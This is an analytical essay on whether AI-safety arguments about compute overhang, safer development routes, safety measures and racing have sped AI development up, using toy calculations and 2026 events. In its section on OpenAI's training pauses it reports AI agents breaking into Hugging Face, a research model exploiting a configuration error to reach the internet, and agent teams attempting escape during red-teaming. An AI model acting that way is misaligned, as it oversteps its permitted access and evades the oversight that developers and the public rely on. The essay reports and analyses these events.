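Suppose that some piece of work speeds up AI by one day now and slows it down by *r* days later, because the easy improvements are already gone. Suppose also that a day in the later period, when AI is very powerful, is worth *v* of today's days. The work costs one day now and returns *r* days worth *v* each, so its net value is

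*rv* − 1.

Christiano guessed that *r* was 0.5 for agents and *v* was about 2. This gives 0.5 × 2 − 1 = 0, so speeding up agents would do neither good nor harm on this count. But he was sympathetic to values of *r* from 0 to 0.9, which give results from −1 to +0.8 when *v* is 2. As the table shows, the result depends heavily on these guesses.

| Days returned later (*r*) | *v* = 2 | *v* = 4 | *v* = 10 |
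|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | +0.8 | +2.6 | +8 |
| 0.5 | 0 | +1 | +4 |
| 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| −0.5 | −2 | −3 | −6 |

Some people have argued for the higher values of *v*. Christiano thought a day in 2023 was worth far more for policymaking than two days a few years before, and he expected the value of a day to double several more times. A reader of Hadshar and Lintz estimated that takeoff time is ten times as valuable for safety research as earlier time. If *v* is 10, hurrying is worthwhile whenever each day of earlier time given up adds more than a tenth of a day of takeoff time.

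The bottom row comes from a footnote in which Christiano limited the whole argument by pointing out that *r* averages zero across all forms of progress. If everything moves forward by a day, every later stage also arrives a day sooner, so no time is regained. If some kinds of work have a positive *r*, others must therefore have a negative one. He expected *r* to be above zero in neglected areas and below it in heavily funded ones. He guessed that software and spending specific to machine learning were probably above zero, while making more or better chips was "well below 0". The −0.5 in the table is only an example of such a value.

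The overhang argument therefore justifies, at best, speeding up only some kinds of work. The more valuable the time late in AI development is, the more harm speeding up the wrong kind does.

The guesses also go out of date. Christiano's 0.5 was for agents when developers were investing billions in larger models and, he supposed, perhaps only millions in agents. Companies have since put a great deal of effort into agents, so speeding them up today would probably win back less time. He also believed that spending heavily on AI in 2012 would have reduced the risk, but that by 2023 speeding up AI in general had a negative expected effect, because society was investing much more in understanding AI and was already on course to scale it up alarmingly quickly.

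### More chips

In February 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that Altman was in talks with the United Arab Emirates and other investors to raise up to $7 trillion for making AI chips. In *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety Strategy*, Lovely argued that the plan contradicted what Altman had written a year before. If a shortage of compute keeps takeoff slow, a huge increase in supply removes that constraint.

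Lovely predicted that Altman would not raise $7 trillion, but even 1% of that would have nearly doubled the previous year's spending on chipmaking equipment. He added that cheaper compute speeds up AI development without necessarily improving anyone's understanding of AI, and said he would like to hear from Altman whether he had changed his mind about overhangs.

One defender of the plan replied that early progress in every technology is safer, because an AGI would then find fewer unexploited opportunities. A critic used two thought experiments to show that this could not be right. If a century of progress in every field happened overnight, takeoff could be over in a day. If everyone on Earth slept for twenty years and then carried on where they had left off, the speed of takeoff would not change. Takeoff slows only if something remains scarce, and most people who made the overhang argument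 thought that this was, at least in large part, chips. The defender admitted that they had perhaps got carried away, and suggested that any chip factories would have been built anyway.

A stronger reply was that chips are most dangerous when they sit idle in large numbers until an AGI can seize them, whereas chips that go straight into use raise capability gradually and let developers learn from failures. This answers part of Lovely's objection. But building factories also makes it possible to produce chips faster later, and the defender who made this reply assumed that new factories would take about five years to deliver and that AGI might arrive around the same time. The extra supply would then arrive during takeoff, when the overhang argument depends on supply being tight.

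The objection is weaker against buying chips that already exist. Christiano noted that if labs bought up all the available chips, they would get one quick boost and then have to wait for manufacturers to make more. Paying for new factories adds capacity, and a very large order for future chips can do the same by persuading manufacturers to expand. In a later comment, Lovely wrote that OpenAI had secured up to $1.5 trillion in compute deals in 2025. Deals that large look much more like expanding capacity than using up existing supply.

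OpenAI's policy proposals raise the same difficulty. In *Governance of superintelligence*, Altman and two colleagues suggested that developers could agree to limit how fast frontier AI capability grows each year. This fits the aim of a slow takeoff. But if chips accumulated while the limit was in force, suddenly repealing it would cause the jump in capability that Altman wanted to avoid. The limit would therefore work better alongside slower growth in chip supply.

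### Training pauses in 2026

OpenAI began to slow some of its work in the summer of 2026, after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In mid-August it was also holding back its largest planned training run. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* quotes OpenAI as saying it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling".

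Another pause followed in September, when a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI tightened security, had teams of agents try to escape, fixed the flaws they found and resumed training on 1 October. The pause lasted 11 days, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*.

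OpenAI said it paused because of security, monitoring and the need for more evidence of alignment. It did not weigh these reasons against the risk of a jump after the pause, although pauses of a few weeks could hardly cause a large one. The pauses also fit another part of Altman's 2023 post, which said developers would probably need to coordinate a slowdown at critical junctures. If the takeoff has begun, this is when a developer should be using the time it saved by hurrying earlier. But the two pauses lasted 25 days in total, involved one company and did not stop all of its research.

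On 7 August, OpenAI found preliminary evidence that its Astra model might have critical cyber capabilities, and moved it to more secure systems. The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports, using data from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), that the graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models) allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the following week. Those allocated to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the fall. These figures imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the GPUs in the workloads OpenAI analysed, and that the total fell by only about 2%.

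So the chips did not pile up unused, and in that narrow sense the restriction created no hardware overhang. But research on other models continued, and any better methods it produced could be used on Astra once the restrictions eased. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* makes the related point that limits on one model may shift compute to other research instead of slowing AI development overall. A partial pause like this causes little delay, and the lost progress is easy to make up.

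### Did the argument drive OpenAI's decisions?

Pachocki's essay of September 2026 is the fullest recent account of OpenAI's reasons for its pace, and it does not use the overhang argument. He thinks the strongest reason to keep training much smarter models quickly is the need for defences against other AI, but he warns that this must not become an excuse for recklessness. He also believes no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer.

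OpenAI's main research goal is also hard to reconcile with the argument. Fortune (2026) reports that the company is pursuing recursive self-improvement, in which AI models design and build their successors with little human help, and that OpenAI says it is making strong progress towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Altman wrote in 2023 that an AGI able to accelerate its own progress could bring major changes surprisingly quickly. A company that wanted above all to lengthen the takeoff would presumably develop this capability last, although some people hope such systems will achieve a breakthrough in safety. Pachocki says OpenAI is pursuing the capability because the company sees no other way to stay at the frontier. He adds that he is not saying researchers should collectively aim to greatly accelerate the field.

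He gives the same reason for why OpenAI wanted so much compute. Around 2017, the company concluded that progress came from larger computers, and it sought far more of them than it had planned. It believed this was the only way to stay at the frontier and influence the effects of AGI. A related but separate argument for speed is that a careful developer must stay ahead of careless ones.

That was about six years before Altman published the overhang argument. The idea was already circulating when he published it, and AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* had listed it among the common objections to slowing down. The dates aren't conclusive, because OpenAI's leaders could have believed the argument privately all along and Pachocki was writing with hindsight.

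How a company treats the chip supply is a better test of its motive than whether it trains large models early. A company that wants to stay at the frontier and a company that wants to use up overhang will both train early, but the first will also want as many new chips as it can get, while the second should worry about enlarging the supply. Altman sought money to enlarge it. Another reader had noticed a smaller mismatch in 2023, when OpenAI said it had postponed the release of GPT-4 partly to reduce acceleration, which would be odd if OpenAI thought a shorter wait was safer.

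Some people had suspected from the start that the argument was a rationalisation. One reviewer told Altman that the part of his draft about continuously releasing weaker systems looked like a reason to keep doing the enjoyable work of advancing AI. A commenter on *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond* said they would not be surprised if the overhang passage justified something Altman wanted to do anyway. Nobody has produced a record of what he was thinking. But the argument does not seem to have been the main reason for OpenAI's decisions, and the company would probably have scaled up at much the same pace without it.

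The argument may have had more influence on people outside the company. The same commenter recalled that, some years earlier, the suggestion that a shorter wait might help coordination had been a "major update". Someone who believed this could be less inclined to oppose OpenAI's pace, although there is no documented case of anyone dropping an objection because of it.

Others still make a case for speed, but Bostrom's, from 2026, rests largely on other grounds.

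Publishing the argument also let critics compare OpenAI's actions with it. Lovely credited the company for making its reasoning public, and he could not have pointed out the contradiction if it hadn't. In the discussion of his article, the defender of the chip plan had linked to Hadshar and Lintz's reconstruction, and the critic responded by quoting its point that a larger supply of chips makes a fast takeoff more likely.

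## Can work on a safer route increase the total danger?

A funder can pick the safest development path and still raise the total danger, because other people decide what to do with the results. For example, some critics of whole brain emulation research think a finished emulation could help humanity, but they fear what AI companies would do with a half-finished one.

### From a ranking to a budget

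*The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* (Eth, 2017) compares three possible routes to AI as capable as a person: programming it from scratch, designing neuromorphic AI, and emulating a particular person's brain.

Eth reports Bostrom's view that neuromorphic AI is more dangerous than either AI built from scratch or a brain emulation. It would be messier than AI built from scratch, and so harder to align with any chosen values. It would also lack the compassion that an emulation should inherit from the person it copies. Eth therefore plots safety against similarity to the human brain as a J-shaped curve. Safety falls as AI becomes more brain-like, then rises steeply as AI approaches a full copy of the brain.

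Bostrom worried about a second transition, from emulations to AI built from scratch. Eth replied that emulations could make that transition safer. He expected people to upload unusually clever and ethical candidates. With enough hardware, these emulations would think much faster than biological humans, and they could give an AI far more feedback about human values. He conceded that an economy full of emulations might be fiercely competitive, which could lead firms to neglect safeguards.

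Eth uses this ranking to argue that people should accelerate the development of nanoscale neural probes, which nobody has yet built. He argues that much of the brain's information processing happens inside cells and that researchers need to observe it in a living brain. Electron microscopes destroy the tissue, MRI scanners are too coarse, and single-cell recording cannot cover large circuits. He concludes that emulation probably requires the probes. Neuromorphic AI could perhaps do without them, since its designers need only general principles and can fill the gaps with their own algorithms. Eth therefore calls the probes a "safeguard technology". He acknowledges that Bostrom and Anders Sandberg thought emulation possible without nanotechnology. If they are right, the probes matter much less.

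The probes would also help neuromorphic AI catch up with AI built from scratch. Eth's answer depends on how far apart the technologies would arrive. Suppose neuromorphic AI would arrive two years before emulation, and AI built from scratch twenty years before either. Bringing emulation forward by three years relative to neuromorphic AI would reverse their order, but bringing neuromorphic AI forward by three years relative to AI built from scratch would not change which of those two comes first. Eth thought something like this was plausible because the two brain-based routes have so much in common.

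He favoured accelerating emulation only if this did not make neuromorphic AI more likely to come first. That condition appears in the paper's body and conclusion but not in its abstract, which Eth (2018) reused to announce the paper on LessWrong.

### Solving part of the problem

*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* challenges the idea that the two brain-based routes would finish close together. Its author thinks that solving nearly all of the emulation problem would be great, but that solving between 5% and 95% of it would be quite bad, because a partial solution yields brain-inspired AI and no emulation.

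Neuroscience advances piecemeal because some brain regions are easier to reach than others, and a neuron's fast electrical signals are easier to model than the slow chemical changes behind learning. Researchers would know how to copy useful parts of the brain long before anyone could copy a whole person, and AI companies are well equipped to use those parts.

A successful project would go through this stage too. Suppose a project has probability *p* of producing an emulation worth *V*, and does harm *H* along the way by helping AI companies. Its expected value is

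*pV* − *H*,

because the harm comes first and success does not undo it. If *p* is 10%, the emulation has to be worth more than ten times the harm.

The author considers several ways around this and finds them all weak. A secret project would have to keep its methods from leaking for many years. A project could try to copy the brain without understanding it, but in practice it would have to build and test partial models, and tools for copying a whole brain would be able to copy a piece of cortex first. Researchers could also use machine learning to fill the gaps in their knowledge, but the result might behave like a person for 30 seconds and then drift away from human behavior, because it would not learn as a person does. This last possibility is a problem for Eth's ranking, because a patched emulation could easily end up at the bottom of his J-curve.

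One commenter, who favours mapping the brain's wiring, mostly agreed with the author about projects that aim at full emulation but wanted to judge narrower projects by what they would reveal. The commenter thought the dangerous knowledge is how the cortex learns, and that a wiring map would add little to what smaller studies have already measured. The commenter also thought a map could help researchers find the groups of neurons behind innate drives such as compassion, which might teach them how to give an AI a good disposition. The author replied that people have often promised a lot of safety for a little acceleration, and that grantmakers have been unable to tell which of them were right.

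### How much harm, and how much help?

The harm from a typical grant may be tiny. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates the effect of spending $100 million on emulation before human-level AI exists. It puts neuroscience's contribution to AI progress at 3%, and the grant's share of a year's relevant neuroscience at 7%. Multiplying these gives 0.21% of a year, so AI would arrive less than a day sooner. The 3% rises to about 10% after allowing for the chance that AI stalls until somebody finds a missing principle in the brain, and AI would then arrive a few days sooner.

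These inputs are guesses. The estimate appears in the appendices to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, and the author notes that an AI model wrote most of them. We can also learn little from an average about the rare project that makes a real breakthrough, which is the kind critics fear. Still, the estimate is a useful check on the partial-success argument. A project too small to get anywhere near an emulation probably does little harm.

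Such a project probably does little good either. The same analysis forecasts human-level AI within 20 years, probably within five to ten, and the earliest human emulations in the mid-2040s if no human-level AI arrives first. Even then, spending $100 million beforehand would bring emulation forward by only about a third of a month.

Supporters of acceleration have arguments besides Eth's. Emulations could make it cheaper to keep a trusted human mind involved in AI development, and would give companies less reason to build AI that lacks human values. Designers might also be less tempted to trade safety for speed, because an emulation that works at all should have roughly human motives.

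These benefits depend heavily on the emulations being fast, cheap and accurate. Eth cited an estimate by the economist Robin Hanson that emulations might think about 1,000 times faster than people. By contrast, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* predicts that early emulations will run at up to about five times human speed and cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour. Eth thought minor mistakes might be tolerable because the brain copes with small disturbances. But common drugs and small genetic differences can change how people think and feel, so a slightly wrong model of learning might produce someone "effectively drunk or insane".

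Emulation could still matter if governments agreed to halt other AI development long enough for emulation to mature. The analysis gives a 1% chance that both the world agrees to such a halt and emulations are useful in this way. People who think a halt is more likely have a better reason to fund emulation now, but they also need to explain how they would keep AI companies from using the partial results.

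### What emulation companies say

Safety is now part of the sales pitch for brain emulation. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports that Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, says it connected an emulation of more than 125,000 neurons to a virtual fly's body. The company's *Announcement* (2026) contrasts its approach with a default in which a few labs build opaque AI and everyone else hopes it is aligned. But it also lists "discovering intelligence algorithms" that evolution invented among the benefits of emulation, and critics of emulation research consider such discoveries the dangerous by-product.

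Eon Systems' *Upload the Human* goes further. It calls uploading "the only credible path to aligned superintelligence" and a digital human "aligned by definition". The text looks like a draft of the company's homepage and may never have been public. Eth claimed neither, and warned that unethical people might get themselves uploaded. He wanted psychologists to help screen emulations for antisocial tendencies.

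Others gave different reasons for their work or left the question open. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, published alongside a 2025 report on the field, argues for emulation as a way to study the brain and its diseases. Fewer than 500 people worldwide work on emulation, according to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*. *Whole brain emulation*, by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, says it may be extremely valuable to find out whether people should work on emulation at all.

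Neuromorphic AI attracts investment without a safety argument. SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026) reports that investors valued Flourish, which develops brain-inspired AI, at $2.5 billion. The company says it aims to use much less power than large language models do. The reported $500 million round is probably more than ten times the world's annual spending on emulation. If Flourish discovers how the cortex learns, an emulation project will have less left to reveal about the brain, and the critic of emulation research accepts that racing to finish an emulation might then make sense.

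The ideas in Eth's paper have reached the industry, since Eon Systems' *Brain emulation so humans can flourish in a world with superintelligence* names Sandberg among the company's advisers. But nobody has documented a grant for neural probes that followed from Eth's argument. Such probes already had other supporters. Eth noted that using nanotechnology to map brain activity was central to the BRAIN Initiative, a multi-billion-dollar American research programme.

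### When safer systems spread

A project can also succeed completely and still increase the number of failures. Suppose a company runs ten systems, each with a 2% chance of a serious failure in any year, so it should expect 10 × 0.02 = 0.2 failures a year. It replaces them with ten systems that each have a 1% chance, and the expected number falls to 0.1. But the new systems seem so reliable that the company soon runs thirty of them, and it should then expect 0.3 failures a year, more than at the start.

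Halving the failure rate reduces the expected number of failures only if use less than doubles. In the example, the company would expect as many failures from twenty of the new systems as it did before the switch. If it also gives the new systems more important jobs, each failure may do more damage.

The expansion counts against the safer design only if the design caused it. If the company was going to run thirty systems anyway, thirty of the old design would have produced 0.6 expected failures, so the replacement halved the danger. The extra twenty systems may also take over work from people or machines that fail more often. And thirty systems do three times as much work as ten, which could be worth the additional failures.

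In a footnote in *AI Safety*, the philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne apply similar reasoning to aviation. Maintenance checklists may have contributed to larger aeroplanes and therefore to deadlier crashes, but most people think mass air travel is worth it. The philosophers would be more troubled by a vehicle that carried millions of people. The benefits of wider use are a good reason to accept the added danger when society can absorb each failure, but a much weaker one when a single failure could be irreversible.

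Anthropic described a real case with some of these features in its 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview. It wrote that the model appeared to be its best aligned so far, but was also more capable than any earlier one and worked more autonomously. *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card* quotes the company's judgement that the model "likely poses the greatest alignment-related risk" of any it had released. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Anthropic compared the model to a seasoned mountaineering guide who may put clients in greater danger than a careless novice would.

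This supports the claim that a better-behaved system can carry more total risk. It is only weak evidence that the good behaviour causes the extra risk, because the model's abilities improved at the same time and Anthropic attributes much of the danger to those abilities.

### Chalk for a doomed climber

Cappelen and colleagues imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. She is four feet off the ground and asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would help her climb higher without saving her from the fall, so giving it to her could turn a few broken bones into a death. They argue that AI safety measures may work like the chalk, and set out the argument in four premises:

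1. *Certain Failure.* AI will have a safety failure at some point. They suggest counting any event that directly kills at least 10,000 people.
2. *Getting Worse.* The more powerful AI is expected to be when it first fails, the worse the world is expected to be.
3. *Comparison.* With safety measures, the expected power of AI at its first failure is higher than without them.
4. *Common Decency.* If people expect an action to make things worse, they should not take it.

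If all four premises are true, people should not provide AI safety measures. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle, since the reasoning seems sound but the conclusion is highly implausible, and ask readers to decide which premise to give up. They exempt ordinary precautions such as sterilising surgical instruments, because clean instruments do not obviously become more dangerous over time.

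An optimist rejects Certain Failure and expects safety to improve faster than the danger grows. This is at least mathematically possible. If the yearly chance of failure started at 1% and halved every year, the chance of ever failing would stay below 2%. Cappelen and colleagues reply that safety always depends on fallible people and devices, which limits how reliable it can become. They add that safety needs ever greater precision, while random use of great power is enough to do damage. If safety and danger stay roughly level, even a brief lapse could be disastrous.

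If the yearly risk never falls below some fixed level, failure is certain in the long run. But if the risk stayed at 0.1% a year, failure would take 1,000 years on average, and those years are worth something. Cappelen and colleagues admit that if damage has a maximum, their argument applies only until AI is powerful enough to cause that much. They doubt that there is a clear maximum, because AI could do worse things than kill everyone. Someone who thinks extinction is about the worst possible outcome can reasonably want to postpone it.

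Others reject Getting Worse because they think people can soften the fall, as a safety net would for the climber. Cappelen and colleagues answer that the same fallible people would have to install the net, and that repairing damage is usually harder than causing it. Softening measures might also make the timing of failures more variable, which can raise the average damage. For example, if damage grows with the square of the number of years before failure, and a failure in year 10 does 100 units of damage, then an even chance of failure in year 5 or year 15 does 125 on average. Cappelen and colleagues make an exception for measures like handles fixed to the rock, which help the climber up and also give her something to grab as she falls, and so could be a good idea even if she falls from higher up.

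The most convincing replies dispute Comparison on the basis of what happens after the first failure. In one of the philosophers' own examples, a terrorist plans to destroy a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000, and only the village can be saved. Saving the village makes the first successful attack much deadlier, but it is obviously the right choice because the town and city will be destroyed either way.

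A toy calculation shows the same thing for AI. Suppose a failure in year *t* does *t* units of damage, and development continues for ten years whatever happens. With a 20% yearly chance of failure, the expected total damage is 0.2 × (1 + 2 + … + 10) = 11 units. Safety measures that cut the yearly chance to 10% make the first failure later and more damaging on average, but they halve the expected total to 5.5 units.

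The anti-safety argument works only if early failures stop AI development, or at least change how people pursue it afterwards. Cappelen and colleagues suggest that a smaller disaster might prompt people to protect themselves against a larger one. They also argue that AI that seems safe could attract more funding and so bring a final catastrophe forward. But they doubt that people would learn enough from repeated AI failures to prevent a disaster, which makes it harder to claim that early failures are useful. OpenAI paused training only briefly after the Hugging Face break-in, which suggests that a minor failure does not stop development, although that incident was far smaller than the failures these philosophers have in mind.

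Even if the argument works, it counts only against measures that let AI become more powerful before it fails. Cappelen and colleagues mention bans on certain kinds of AI research and restrictions on hardware as possible consequences of taking the argument seriously. Those measures would instead limit how powerful AI becomes.

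## Have safety arguments been used to support an AI race?

Bans and hardware limits hold back dangerous AI only if everyone able to build it accepts them. A developer who expects others to refuse may conclude that the safest course is to arrive first. Spelled out, the reasoning is:

1. Somebody will soon build very powerful AI, whatever we do.
2. Whoever gets there first will largely decide what happens next.
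3. A careless or hostile developer would probably lose control of the AI or use it badly.
4. We would do better.
5. So we should get there first, even if we have to hurry.

"We" may be a company or a country. The second premise often rests on what Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage, a lead big enough to let its holder dominate the world. According to *Counter considerations on AI arms races*, people who favour racing seldom use his term but depend on something like it. This argument favours speed only because of who else is racing, whereas the overhang argument holds that building early makes takeoff slower for everyone.

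### How a warning becomes a reason to hurry

Some made-up numbers show what a risk assessment can do to this reasoning. Suppose a careful developer that arrives first has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe if it worked at its own pace and a 15% chance if it hurried. For a careless rival the figure is 30%. At the careful pace each is equally likely to arrive first, and hurrying raises the careful developer's chance to 80%. The total danger at the careful pace is

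0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 30% = 17.5%.

If the careful developer hurries, the figure is 18%, so it has no reason to hurry. A safety researcher then convinces the developer that careless AI is twice as dangerous as it had thought, which gives the second row of the table.

| Danger if the rival arrives first | Careful pace | Hurrying, rival does not respond | Hurrying, rival keeps up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17.5% | 18% | 22.5% |
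| 60% | 32.5% | 24% | 37.5% |

Hurrying now cuts the danger from 32.5% to 24%, so the researcher, who wanted people to be more careful, has given the most careful developer a reason to speed up. But if the rival speeds up too and the odds return to even, the danger is higher than it was before anyone hurried. The last column understates that danger because it leaves out the extra risk from the rival's haste.

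In a 2023 essay in Time, a researcher who had surveyed more than 550 AI researchers about the risks made this objection without the arithmetic. One side can win a classic arms race, but with AI "the winner may be advanced AI itself". The essay compares the situation to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. One person thinks the ice may break if they sprint, but Bob might sprint anyway, and they bet that they can do it more carefully than he would. Whether sprinting makes sense depends on how much safer a slower pace is, how bad it is to come second and how the others respond. People on the ice can also talk to each other, which the essay argues they had scarcely tried.

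The essay also asks whose interests a race serves. Most people may not care whether Meta beats Microsoft, but researchers and investors seeking fame and fortune might care a great deal, and talk of a race makes their ambition look like a duty. This matters most for the fourth premise, because nearly every developer can believe that it is the careful one.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) recalls that he founded Anthropic, now a leading AI company, on the view that a careful developer could lower the risk from the whole industry. He denies that this meant "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI". He wanted to set an example that market pressure would make others follow. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice attracted them to Anthropic, and says those companies then take more interest in it. But he concedes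 that the strategy works better for a company in the lead, and that "being ahead also accelerates the field". His account was written with hindsight, and nobody can observe how the industry would have developed without Anthropic, but it is better evidence than most that an assessment of risk influenced a decision to build.

### A safety researcher's case for winning

Leopold Aschenbrenner applied the argument to a whole country in a 165-page series of essays published in June 2024. He had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI much smarter than people, until OpenAI fired him that April. He says he had asked outside experts to comment on a safety document and the company treated this as a leak, according to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*.

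In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner (2024) expected automated researchers to compress a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less. He called controlling the resulting systems an unsolved but solvable problem, and warned that failure "could easily be catastrophic".

In the Situational Awareness chapter on China, Leopold Aschenbrenner used this danger to argue that the United States must win the AI race. He thought that with a two-month lead, it would have "no margin at all for safety" and would race through the most dangerous period without stopping. With a two-year lead, it could stop for perhaps six months at a critical moment, or move a large share of its computing power to safety research.

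Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness" dismissed a safety treaty as "fanciful". He argued that governments that feared AI enough to want a treaty would also realise that a country that fell a few months behind might never catch up, so each would be tempted to cheat. Under the arms control of the 1980s, by contrast, both superpowers kept thousands of warheads, and neither could gain much by secretly building more. He thought America should offer its rivals a deal only once they knew they had lost.

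A country can widen its lead in AI by moving faster, slowing its rival down or stopping the rival from copying its work, and only moving faster takes time away from safety research. Aschenbrenner's most urgent demand was for security at the AI labs, which he expected to leak key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months. But he also wanted speed, and proposed pooling Western scientists and using "every GPU we can find". He thought a tight race was the most dangerous situation, and said that China's leaders did not yet recognize the importance of AGI. A loud American campaign to win seems likely to change that, which could tighten the race.

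The chapter "IV. The Project" of *Situational Awareness* predicts that the government will take charge of AGI by 2027 or 2028. It describes its main claim as "not normative, but descriptive", but it also calls this government project the only sane option, so a reader could reasonably take the chapter as advice.

Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, worried that leaders persuaded that an existential contest will be over in a few years "could potentially rationalize almost anything" to win it. He cited the precedent of domino theory, the Cold War fear that if one country fell to communism its neighbours would follow, which helped lead America into the Vietnam War. He also doubted that AGI would come by 2027, partly because the models of 2024 reasoned so badly. Those doubts look weaker now. According to Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, most of the technical and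 infrastructure forecasts he examined had come true, gained support or stayed on track by May 2026. But the worry about leaders would still apply if the 2027 forecast were right, and if anything, leaders with good reason to believe it would be more tempted to justify extreme measures.

### What officials and investors took from it

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI (quoted in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, 2025). The recommendation came five months after Aschenbrenner's essay and closely resembles the government project it describes. But the Manhattan Project is the first comparison many people would think of, so the resemblance alone does not show that the commissioners got the idea from him.

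Other evidence of official influence is thin. The notes of *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) link to the Commission's report, a post by the president's daughter Ivanka Trump and the essay. These links show only that the authors considered all three relevant. An anonymous forum post, *Antidote to situational awareness*, claims that the essay deeply influenced the national security establishment and the Trump administration, but its only evidence is that Ivanka Trump shared the essay.

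The government's later actions fit that claim badly. Dubach found that by May 2026, most of the essay's political prescriptions remained unfulfilled or policy had moved the other way. The labs had not merged, Congress had not appropriated trillions, and the government had loosened export controls. Some of the essay's deadlines run to 2028 or later, so this verdict is provisional.

People who took AGI seriously also objected to the Commission's proposal. Tegmark (2024), in *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project*, replied that "an AGI race is a suicide race". Chessen and Martell (2025) accepted that America should lead but preferred the broader Apollo programme as a model. TechCrunch's *Eric Schmidt argues against a Manhattan Project for AGI* covers a policy paper in which former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, Alexandr Wang of Scale AI and Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety opposed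 such a project.

Investors are a clearer case. Aschenbrenner launched an AI investment fund alongside the essay, and it manages more than $1.5 billion, according to a course page at Aalborg University. His forecast of rapid AI growth can attract investors who don't share his fear of losing control, and owning shares doesn't commit them to using America's lead to work on safety. The fund also gives him a financial interest in people believing the forecast, which is a reason to check his reasoning but not evidence that it is wrong.

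### Who decides how safe is safe enough?

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, make a broader accusation in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*. They argue that AI companies and safety organisations have used an alleged arms race and "speculative" existential risks to speed up the military's adoption of AI, and have in the process lowered the standards that dangerous machinery normally has to meet.

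The argument builds on the work of Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of risk analysis. Starr helped develop the bomb that destroyed Hiroshima and thought President Truman was right to use it. He later worked on commercial nuclear power, where he had to ask how much risk a reactor could impose on the people around it.

In Khlaaf and Myers West's account, Starr held that experts should estimate how likely and how severe each kind of harm would be, and that society should then decide, through its institutions, how much of that risk to accept in return for the benefits. Starr thought the technologist's role in a democracy ends with the estimate, and regarded experts who also made the decision as a sign of an autocratic society.

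He also distinguished two ways of counting harm. One person disabled for a year loses as many days as 365 people disabled for a day each. Under what he called an individual value system, the first case is worse because each further day harms that person more. Military organisations and autocracies give more weight to the survival of the whole, while democracies mix the two approaches. The argument that the nation must win almost regardless of the harm clearly fits the approach of military organisations and autocracies, and Khlaaf and Myers West see American AI policy moving in that direction.

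The race argument leaves out Starr's second step. A developer estimates that a rival would be dangerous, decides that its own smaller risk is therefore acceptable, and goes ahead on behalf of everyone who would bear that risk, without needing anyone outside the company to agree.

Khlaaf and Myers West think changes in vocabulary make this easier to overlook. In engineering, a safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular environment. The required level of safety is set first, often as a number. On one common scale with four levels, a safety function at the strictest level may fail between once in 100,000 and once in 10,000 times when it is needed, and at the loosest between once in 100 and once in ten.

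Google DeepMind's safety framework instead described a robustness target based on a safety case. Khlaaf and Myers West object that this reverses the order, because a safety case is supposed to show that a system meets a target somebody else has already justified. They similarly criticize an "affirmative case" that a model will not try to undermine its developer's safety measures or cause a "large-scale catastrophe". The labs gave no probability for this and did not say what counts as a catastrophe.

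The meaning of "red-teaming" has also changed. In cybersecurity, it means staging a realistic attack to test whether an organisation can detect and respond to it. AI companies use the term for prompting a model until it produces something harmful and then adjusting its safeguards. That may be useful, but it does not show whether the model can safely help a military choose targets. Khlaaf and Myers West contrast general tests of AI with aviation, where regulators approve a particular design against particular requirements rather than certifying vehicles in general.

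Their main military example is Task Force Lima, which the US Department of Defense set up to develop a way to evaluate general-purpose AI models. They write that it tested broad capabilities instead of following established safety practice, and that it ended with a new unit for "rapid user-centric experimentation". Yet the Navy's chief information officer had warned that commercial models have inherent security vulnerabilities and did not recommend them for operational use. For example, attackers can tamper with a model's training data. A country that lowers its standards to beat its rivals may therefore make its own systems easier for them to attack, which is the "self-fulfilling prophecy" of the paper's subtitle.

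### How much of this is documented?

The claims about vocabulary are well supported, since anyone can compare the companies' frameworks with engineering definitions. The criticism that those frameworks lacked agreed numerical thresholds is also fair. But Khlaaf and Myers West do not cite a case in which an official approved a weapon because the term "safety case" had misled them. Their claim that such language "can mislead" the people responsible for military risk is plausible, but it is a prediction.

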